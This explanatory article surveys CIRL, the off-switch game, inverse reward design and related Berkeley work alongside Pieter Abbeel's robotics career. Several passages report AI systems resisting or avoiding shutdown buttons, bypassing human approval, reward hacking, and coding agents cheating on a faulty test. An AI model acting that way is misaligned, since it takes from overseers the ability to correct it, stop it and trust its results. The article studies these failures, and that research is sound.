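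Their version makes it easy to compare different kinds of error. In the example above, if a nervous human blocks every bad action but also half of the good ones, waiting is worth 4, no better than acting. If a lenient human allows every good action and blocks only one bad action in ten, waiting is worth 4.4. Wängberg and colleagues generalized the original trade-off, which still holds in their version.

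Hadfield-Menell and colleagues themselves pointed out a more serious limit. In their game, the human's decision is the only source of information about U. If there were another source, the robot might disable its switch, learn what it needs and then decide for itself. In the example, a robot that could discover U alone would get 8, compared with 6.8 if it waited for a human who is right 90% of the time.

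The game also lasts only one round, and the robot loses nothing by asking the human. In *CIRL corrigibility is fragile*, Freedman and Gleave (2022) considered a game of 100 rounds with one action worth −1 and another worth +1. The robot proposes the bad action and the human tells it to shut down. The robot learns that this action is bad, but it stays on because it has 99 more rounds to find a better one. Giving the human a third answer, "wait", solves this problem, since an order to shut down then means no action is worth trying.

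Feedback is harder to handle when giving it burdens the human. A household robot that asked permission before picking up each mug would be safe but practically useless, so the best policy is sometimes to act without asking. Freedman and Gleave suggested treating corrigibility as a matter of degree.

Even one round with a perfectly rational human and free feedback isn't enough if the two players see different things. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, work from the center that Russell co-wrote, gave the example of an assistant that has code for deleting files. Only the human knows whether the computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and only the assistant knows whether the code is legacy or modern. All four combinations are equally likely, and running the code has these payoffs:

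| Computer | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always waits, the human should allow the code only on version 2.0, for an average of (−1 + 5)/4 = 1. The pair does better if the assistant runs legacy code without asking and waits only when the code is modern. This yields (3 − 1 + 0 + 5)/4 = 1.75, the best they can do. The assistant bypasses the human, even though the human is rational and they share the same interests, because the human can't see which code they are approving.

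If the assistant could tell the human which type of code it had, the human could make the right choice every time, for an average payoff of 2, and the assistant could always wait. But Garber and colleagues proved that giving the human more information, or letting the assistant send a few more messages, sometimes makes the assistant wait less often. These changes never lower the best achievable payoff, so a designer who cares about both payoff and deference may have to give up some of one to get more of the other.

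### When the robot's model is wrong

All these variants assume that the robot reasons from correct probabilities. In *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, Carey (2017) showed what can happen when a programmer makes a mistake. A robot can take a safe action worth 1 or a risky one worth 2 − 52θ, where θ is equally likely to be 0 or 1, so the risky action is worth either 2 or −50. One time in ten, a sign error makes the robot calculate 2 + 52θ instead, which gives 2 or 54. Both are more than 1, so the robot takes the risky action whatever the human communicates about θ.

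The human loses 50 in the 5% of cases where this failure occurs, or 2.5 on average, and can never gain more than 2 in the others. A shutdown button doesn't help, because the faulty robot has no reason to obey it. The robot is unsure about θ but not about the formula that contains θ. The original theorem doesn't apply because it requires the robot's beliefs to be correct, yet people most need a shutdown button when something they relied on has failed.

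Carey then hard-coded the robot to obey the button. The human could now order the safe action and press the button if the robot disobeyed, which gave an average of 0.9. But when the faulty robot could take a route that avoided the button, it did. A large reward for shutting down made the working robot shut down as well. A reward equal to what the robot would lose by shutting down worked if avoiding the button left the robot slightly worse off, but not if it left the robot slightly better off. Carey argued that shutdown should instead rely on a small module that people can verify, and that it should work even if the rest of the system contains large errors.

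Gleave replied in the comments on *CIRL corrigibility is fragile* that any method can fail if people implement it wrongly. To Gleave's knowledge, the CIRL researchers never thought they had solved corrigibility under Carey's assumptions. But Gleave also thought the problem becomes worse as a robot learns, because the robot becomes less uncertain and so has less incentive to defer. This is harmless only if the robot has learned the right thing. A robot convinced that someone loves vanilla ice cream, for example, may dismiss their request for chocolate as a mistake.

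Hadfield-Menell discussed a similar worry with Filan, who would have preferred a robot that obeys without first calculating whether to. He pointed to a later game he had studied with Milli, Dragan and Russell, though not Abbeel. In each round, the human orders one of ten actions, and the robot may choose a different one. A robot that weighed the orders against its own estimate of what the human wanted earned more reward than one that always obeyed, as long as it knew all the features that mattered to the human. If features were missing, it could become confidently wrong and might even disobey in the first round. Extra features that were irrelevant did little harm.

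He concluded that a robot should obey for a long initial period unless its designers are confident they have identified the relevant features. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) described Milli's group and Carey as disagreeing over whether the behavior of such robots is desirable or a flaw. The missing-features result supports Carey's caution, since designers often can't tell what they have left out.

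### A written reward as evidence

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) deals with designers who forget something when they write a reward function. In the paper's example, an engineer called Alice wants a robot to reach a target quickly while keeping off the grass. She tests her reward function on maps of dirt and grass, where it works well. The robot then encounters lava, which the reward function doesn't penalize, and drives straight into it.

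The function Alice wrote is a proxy reward, a stand-in for the one she meant. Proxies can also fail through reward hacking, in which a machine scores well without doing what its designer wanted. In one racing game, a boat circled in place to collect points instead of finishing the race. AI agents still hack rewards in 2026. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave coding agents a faulty test that they could pass only by cheating, which was forbidden. When working alone, 7% cheated, compared with 94% after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted.

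In inverse reward design, the robot treats the reward Alice wrote as evidence of what she meant, and must interpret it in the context of the training maps she wrote it for. Her choice shows that she liked the behavior it produced on those maps. A reward function that also penalized lava would have produced the same behavior there, so the robot should consider it just as likely as the one she wrote.

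As before, rewards are weighted sums of features. Let w̃ be the weights Alice wrote and w a candidate for the weights she meant. The robot's belief in w after seeing w̃ is

P(w | w̃) ∝ P(w) × exp(β w · φ̃) / Z(w).

P(w) is the prior probability of w. φ̃ is the list of feature totals that a robot following w̃ collects in training, the same quantity as the feature expectations in Abbeel's 2004 work, so w · φ̃ is the value of that behavior if Alice meant w. β is higher the better Alice is at designing rewards. Z(w) is the sum of the same exponential over every reward function she could have written. A candidate w therefore gains probability only if Alice's choice did well under it compared with her alternatives.

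Calculating Z(w) exactly would require solving a planning problem for each of those alternatives. The researchers tried two shortcuts. One was to sample the alternatives at random. The other was to work out how the robot would behave in training under Alice's reward, treat this behavior as if she had demonstrated it β times, and run maximum-entropy IRL on the demonstrations. This turns the problem into the kind of inference from behavior that Abbeel had studied with Ng.

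To account for its uncertainty, the robot samples possible reward weights from its belief distribution and picks the path with the highest worst-case reward across the sample. It doesn't maximize the average reward, because that would ignore how much the possible weights vary.

Suppose each dirt square gives a reward of −1. A short path crosses two dirt squares and two lava squares, and a long path crosses eight dirt squares. Alice's reward function gives lava a weight of 0. Her training maps had no lava, so the lava total in φ̃ is 0 and the lava weight has no effect on w · φ̃. It has no effect on Z(w) either, since no reward function could have led the robot into lava on those maps. If lava weights of −10, 0 and +10 were equally likely beforehand, they remain equally likely given Alice's reward function.

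| Path | Lava weight −10 | Lava weight 0 | Lava weight +10 | Average | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short, through lava | −22 | −2 | 18 | −2 | −22 |
| Long, dirt only | −8 | −8 | −8 | −8 | −8 |

A robot that takes Alice's reward literally and one that maximizes the average both choose the short path through the lava, while a robot that plans for the worst case goes around it.

The researchers found that taking the worst case separately at each step was more reliable in practice. One sample that is pessimistic about lava is then enough, whereas a worst case over the whole path needs one sample that is pessimistic about every type of terrain. Worst-case planning also needs a baseline, because changing which feature values count as zero can change the chosen path. Of the baselines they tried, the average feature totals from training worked best.

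### The Lavaland tests

The researchers tested the method on simulated grid maps called Lavaland. The training maps were 70% dirt and 30% grass, and the test maps were 66.5% dirt, 28.5% grass and 5% lava. The main measure was the share of runs in which the robot entered lava.

In two of the four tests, the robot could observe terrain features directly. One test gave it a separate lava indicator that was never active in training. The other gave it two sensors that agreed on every training map. On the test maps, lava registered as grass on one sensor and as the target on the second, so a robot that relied on the second sensor would seek out lava. Inverse reward design reduced entries into lava in both tests. In the two-sensor test, the robot headed for squares that both sensors identified as the target.

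The other two tests hid the terrain type. For each square, the robot received 50 numbers drawn from a distribution that depended on the terrain, with no indicator for lava. The intended values were +1 for the target, +0.1 for dirt and −0.2 for grass. In one version, a linear formula fitted to 1,000 examples predicted the reward directly from the 50 numbers, and the results were much like those with visible features. In the other version, a classifier first labeled each square as dirt, grass or target. All the methods did much worse, partly because the classifier was fairly likely to label at least one lava square as a target. The paper shows the shares of runs only in a bar chart, without exact percentages.

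The tests show that the method can avoid a danger its designer never mentioned, but the rewards in these tests weren't designed by people. In the tests with visible features, the program picked the proxy at random. Ratner, Hadfield-Menell and Dragan used the same idea with real users in *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018). Users wrote a separate reward for each training environment, and the software inferred one common reward from all of them. Across a grid world and a robot-arm task, this took users 51.4% less time than writing one reward to cover all the environments, and it led to 69.8% less regret in new environments. The robot planned with the average inferred reward, so the study supports treating rewards as evidence but doesn't test worst-case planning.

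### Gold, cost and missing rewards

A robot that plans for the worst case avoids good surprises as well as bad ones. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues noted that their robot would stay away from an unfamiliar pot of gold. If the strange squares in the example were worth +10 each, the robot would give up 26 points by going around them. The researchers expected that the robot would need to ask the designer further questions.

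*Active Inverse Reward Design* (Mindermann, Shah and colleagues, 2018) developed this idea. In its example, a shopper's reward function makes a program choose a $7 nonstop daytime flight, but she forgets to penalize overnight flights. Her reward function shows which flight she likes best in training, but not whether she would prefer a cheap overnight flight or a more expensive daytime one. The program therefore asks her to choose between two reward functions, one that would buy a $6 overnight flight and one that would buy an $8 daytime flight. In simulations, as few as five small queries like this led to better choices in new environments than ordinary inverse reward design did.

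Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also acknowledged that the method has to solve planning problems while it infers the reward, which takes a lot of computation in complex environments. Their model of Alice's mistakes was simple and left out systematic biases. The candidate rewards were also all linear, so there may be no good one among them. If the features were the red, green and blue values of each square's color, probably no weighted sum of them would penalize lava and still value the other terrain correctly. Mindermann and colleagues eased this restriction by inferring nonlinear rewards from questions about linear ones, but the true reward, or something close to it, still has to be among the candidates. Carey's faulty robot failed because the correct formula was not among its candidates.

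## Later papers with the center, and the companies (2017 to 2021)

In November 2017 Abbeel announced a new robotics company, and *Inverse Reward Design* went online the same month. The usual account of his career follows the press coverage of the company, in which a professor joins OpenAI, the laboratory that Elon Musk co-founded, and then gives up research for a startup. A syndicated New York Times report, which Gulf News ran as *Researchers quit Musk for robotics start-up*, presented the events in that order. Abbeel encouraged this reading when he described a former OpenAI colleague, Andrej Karpathy, as leaving research to put it into practice at Tesla, and added, "That same thing goes for us."

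Abbeel stayed at Berkeley, where he became a full professor in 2017, and he co-wrote at least five more papers with the center's researchers by the end of 2021.

| Year | Companies | Work with the center's researchers |
|---|---|---|
| 2014 | Co-founds Gradescope | Center not yet founded |
| 2016 | Joins OpenAI | Cooperative IRL; the off-switch game |
| 2017 | Leaves OpenAI; co-founds Embodied Intelligence | Inverse reward design |
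| 2018 | Turnitin buys Gradescope | Submits a paper on inferring preferences from the state of a room |
| 2019 | Embodied Intelligence, now Covariant, prepares its launch | Publishes the room paper and one on cooperating with people in a cooking game |
| 2020 | Covariant launches publicly and raises $40 million | A comparison of assistance with reward learning |
| 2021 | Covariant raises $80 million; Abbeel joins AIX Ventures | Papers on inferring skills from a snapshot and on imitation from images |

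The publication dates show that Abbeel did not simply leave the center for the company. Papers often appear long after the work is done, so a few from 2018 could have come from work that predated the company, but those from 2020 and 2021 are harder to explain that way. The dates don't show how he divided his time, and these papers were a small share of what his laboratory published.

### The companies before Covariant

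In 2014, before the center existed, Abbeel founded Gradescope, an online grading system, with Arjun Singh, Sergey Karayev and Ibrahim Awwal. Turnitin, which sells plagiarism-detection software, bought the company in 2018.

OpenAI was a nonprofit research laboratory when Abbeel joined in 2016. Computable, a technology publication, described it in 2017 as an organization trying to map the consequences of AI for humanity. His OpenAI affiliation appears on two of the papers he wrote with Russell's group, so he continued to work on the center's questions while there, although much of his work at OpenAI was on reinforcement learning and robots. Wilkins, in *Why Did a "Star" A.I. Expert Leave Elon Musk's OpenAI?*, put his stay at two years. It must have been a little shorter, because OpenAI was less than two years old when he left.

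Abbeel founded Embodied Intelligence with three of his Berkeley students, Peter Chen, Rocky Duan and Tianhao Zhang. Chen and Duan had also worked at OpenAI, and Zhang at Microsoft. They began with $7 million from Amplify Partners and other investors. Cong Wang, a roboticist who had overlapped with Abbeel at Berkeley, told Wilkins that he believed in robot learning but had "no idea how to cash out that thing as an industry."

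### Teaching a robot to pick things up

The founders first talked mostly about factories. MIT Technology Review's *These AI Hotshots Plan to Reboot Manufacturing by Jumping Inside Robots* (2017) listed picking complex shapes out of bins, assembling electronics, and handling wires, cables and fabrics. By the time they launched publicly as Covariant in January 2020, they were selling robots for warehouses.

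Warehouses had already automated much of the carrying with conveyors and mobile robots. People still did most of the handling: finding an item in a bin, grasping it, scanning it and putting it in the right box. Abbeel told the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM, 2022) that traditional automation can do the carrying, but handling requires a robot that reacts to what it sees. Unlike a car factory's robot, which can repeat one exact motion all day, a picking robot has to handle new objects and familiar ones half buried under others.

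The company's first answer was learning from demonstration. A person put on a virtual reality headset and controlled the robot's arms through hand-held motion trackers. The software recorded what the robot's cameras saw and what the person did in response, and a neural network learned to predict the action from the image. In its simplest form, this kind of training adjusts the network π to reduce

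Σ ‖π(oᵢ) − aᵢ‖²,

where oᵢ is the image at moment i and aᵢ is the action the person took. The formula contains no reward function. Abbeel's 2004 algorithm guessed what the driver valued and then planned for it, while this method copies the person's response to each situation directly.

In Robotics 24/7's *60 Seconds with Pieter Abbeel, professor at University of California Berkeley*, Abbeel estimated that a person had to demonstrate an action to a robot 100 to 1,000 times, at a rate of 100 or more an hour. The robot then usually succeeded 80% to 90% of the time, which is impressive in a laboratory but nearly useless in a warehouse. In an August 2021 interview, Weights & Biases' *Pieter Abbeel*, he put the commercially viable range at 99.5% to 99.9%. Over 1,000 picks, a robot in that range would fail one to five times, compared with 100 to 200 times at the lower rate. A robot that makes a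 mistake also seldom stops and signals for help. It may send the wrong item down the line, and fixing that can take longer than doing the job by hand.

Demonstrations were therefore a starting point. A robot that learns only by trial and error wastes most of its early attempts on actions that accomplish nothing. If it first imitates a person, it starts near a reasonable solution, which reinforcement learning can then refine. Abbeel also described easier ways to collect examples: a person could move a suction cup by hand, without the robot, or mark on a photograph where to grip. These examples are less precise than a full demonstration, but people can produce many more of them.

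By 2020, Abbeel's imitation learning also included learning from another algorithm's demonstrations of perception and grasping, according to Wired's report on the launch, *AI Helps Warehouse Robots Pick Up New Tricks*. The robots also used reinforcement learning, partly to handle unfamiliar shapes, and meta-learning, which improves the learning process itself. *Packing Robots Get a Grip* reported that one neural network handled around 10,000 different items and could share skills between arms from different manufacturers.

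Covariant and the automation company Knapp installed the first commercial robots for Obeta, a German electrical supplies company, where they picked boxes and bags. The best evidence for the technology came from a controlled test by ABB, a large robot maker looking for a partner. ABB sent several companies boxes of objects to pick, and its head of service robotics said that only Covariant's system consistently picked everything. A Knapp vice president said the robots matched human pickers at the start of a shift. However, Knapp was selling these systems, and ABB soon became a Covariant partner too.

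Outsiders were less sure how much of the success came from AI. Melonee Wise, who ran the warehouse robot company Fetch, pointed out that a simple system with a good gripper can be very reliable if the objects don't vary much. Covariant kept some technical details secret, which made her point hard to test. Abbeel admitted that the robots didn't generalize as people do. Someone who packs groceries in the morning can pack shoes in the afternoon, but Covariant needed a good amount of new data whenever it entered a new industry.

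### A given objective

Covariant adopted the use of demonstrations from Abbeel's earlier research, but the methods he described publicly did not involve inferring what the demonstrator wanted. Engineers set the objective by deciding which actions to imitate and how to score the results. Abbeel told Weights & Biases that when reliability stalled, they might redesign the network, label the data differently or "choose a new loss function", a formula for measuring the network's errors. Similarly, in the 2007 helicopter work, people adjusted the reward weights by hand after watching the helicopter fly. Covariant's exact formulas are not public, so it may have used some form of inference, but its work gave it little need to.

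A customer's order already specifies which item should go in which box. An engineer can easily list the other requirements, such as not tearing the packaging or flinging neighboring items out of the bin, and can check them fairly easily. In the terms of cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, there is hardly any hidden θ. The company had to get a robot to do a known task almost every time, while the center was working on tasks that nobody can fully specify. This difference in subject is the part of the common account that is correct.

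### What a room reveals

*Inverse Reward Design* had left open how a cautious robot can learn which unfamiliar things matter. Rohin Shah, a doctoral student at the center, took up this problem with Dmitrii Krasheninnikov, Jordan Alexander, Abbeel and Dragan in *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (2019). Shah proposed that the robot could learn from the state in which it finds its surroundings, which requires no extra work from the designer. People have usually been acting in a place long before a robot arrives, so if a fragile vase stands intact in the middle of a busy room, they have probably been walking around it.

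The robot treats the current state s₀ as evidence about the person's reward weights θ. It considers every sequence of states and actions τ that could have ended in s₀, and asks how likely each one would be if the person had those weights:

P(s₀ | θ) = Σ P(τ | θ), summed over every τ that ends in s₀.

This is inverse reinforcement learning without a demonstration. The robot never saw the person act, so it averages over everything the person might have done.

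Suppose someone who doesn't care about the vase has a 10% chance of knocking it over each day, and someone who does care never breaks it. With the careless person, the vase has a 0.9²⁰ chance of surviving 20 days, or about 12%. If the robot started with even odds that the person cares, finding the vase intact after 20 days would raise that probability to 1/(1 + 0.12), or about 89%. Finding it intact after five days would raise it to only about 63%. A vase in a corner where nobody walks would survive either way, so the robot would learn nothing from it.

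Shah and colleagues tested this in small grid worlds. The robot, told only to reach a destination, went around a vase on the direct route and kept out of the way of a moving toy train. In another test the train needed batteries, and the robot inferred from the running train and the depleted supply that it should use another battery. A robot that only tried to leave the world unchanged would have preserved the batteries and let the train stop. The new method failed in the test where the vase stood away from the person's usual path, as expected from the calculation.

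The method requires knowing how the world works, roughly how long people have been acting in it, and what it might have been like before. It can't help with Lavaland, where nobody had walked near the lava and left traces of avoiding it.

Summing over every possible past is feasible on a small grid but not in a realistic environment. David Lindner, Shah, Abbeel and Dragan addressed this problem in *Learning What To Do by Simulating the Past* (2021). They trained neural networks to work backward from a state to the actions that probably led to it. Their algorithm then compared the features of these reconstructed pasts with the features of behavior simulated forward under its current estimate of the reward. Abbeel's 2004 algorithm had compared a learner with an expert in much the same way. In a physics simulator, the 2021 algorithm could reproduce some skills, such as balancing, from a single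 snapshot of an agent performing them.

### Cooking with a partner

A second line of work concerned the assumption, in optimal play of cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, that the human and the machine have agreed beforehand on how to act. In *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (2019), Micah Carroll, Shah, Abbeel, Dragan and three others studied a version of this problem in which both partners know the goal from the start and the machine has to learn how people behave.

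Some programs mastered games such as Go by training against themselves. This is fairly safe in a contest with one winner, because an opponent who plays worse than expected only makes winning easier. But in a cooperative game, a partner's unexpected move can ruin the plan. For example, two players in a corridor might score 10 if they both keep left or both keep right, and nothing otherwise. A program training with a copy of itself may settle on the left and score 10 every time. If 70% of people keep right, that program will average 3 with them, while a program that has learned their habit and keeps right will average 7.

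Carroll and colleagues used a simplified form of the video game *Overcooked*. Two cooks put three onions in a pot, wait 20 time steps for the soup, pour it into a dish and serve it for 20 points. The researchers built five kitchens that demanded different kinds of coordination. In one, the cooks moved around a narrow ring, where they could easily block each other. In another, a counter separated them, so neither could make soup alone.

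They recorded pairs of people playing and trained a network to imitate them. They then trained an agent to cook with this imitation, and compared it with agents trained by self-play or with a population of other agents. For tests in simulation, they built a second human model from separate recordings, so the agent couldn't exploit quirks of the model it had trained with. Over rounds of 400 time steps, the agents trained without human data did very well with copies of themselves and much worse with the simulated person. The agent trained with human data did significantly better with the simulated person than they did.

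The researchers then recruited 60 people online, each of whom played all five kitchens with one type of agent. On average, the agent trained with human data scored significantly higher than the other two, although its advantage was smaller than in simulation. It did better mainly because it adapted to its partner, for example by changing direction when the person came the other way.

The result supports modeling people, even crudely, over assuming that they will play like the machine. But everyone in the *Overcooked* study shared the goal of making soup, so the experiment measures coordination on a known goal, not value alignment. In that respect, the study is closer to Covariant's work than the room paper is.

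Abbeel's other two papers with the group were narrower. *Benefits of Assistance over Reward Learning* (2020), which Shah wrote with Abbeel, Dragan, Russell and others, argued against learning a reward first and acting on it afterward. A robot baking a pie for someone who is busy can make the dough now and ask about the filling later, but only if it plans its work and its questions together. *An Empirical Investigation of Representation Learning for Imitation* (2021) tested whether pretraining on images helps machines imitate demonstrations. Pretraining added little to a well-tuned baseline trained on altered copies of the images.

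### Views on risk, and Amazon

In interviews about Covariant, Abbeel treated failure mainly as a problem of reliability and cost. When ACM asked him in August 2022 what he was working on, he said the academic question that interested him most at the time was how to build agents that could invent their own tasks and later learn a person's task quickly, with as little human effort as possible. His answer suggests that value alignment was not his main interest. The accompanying biography lists his Berkeley laboratories and Covariant but not the center, though this is weak evidence about his role there because the biography accompanied a prize for robot learning.

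Abbeel took his clearest public position on AI risk in May 2024, when he and 24 co-authors, including Russell, Dragan, Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, published *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* in the journal *Science*. They warned that people could irreversibly lose control of autonomous AI systems, and urged large technology companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethical use. Abbeel was willing to endorse the joint paper, but it doesn't show which of its arguments mattered most to him.

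Three months later Amazon hired Abbeel, Chen, Duan and about a quarter of Covariant's staff, and took a non-exclusive license to its robotics models. According to a later whistleblower complaint, the price was $380 million, with another $20 million due after a year. Investors had valued Covariant at $625 million in 2023.

In December 2025 Amazon put Abbeel in charge of its large language model work, and he kept his role in robotics. A year later the company's Frontier Model Research group released Ergo, a model for software engineering and office tasks whose trained weights anyone can download. The announcement from Amazon (2026) is credited to the group as a whole, so it doesn't establish what Abbeel contributed. He is still a professor at Berkeley. Lists of the center's faculty still include him, but they draw on a 2019 roster and are poor evidence that he is active there now.
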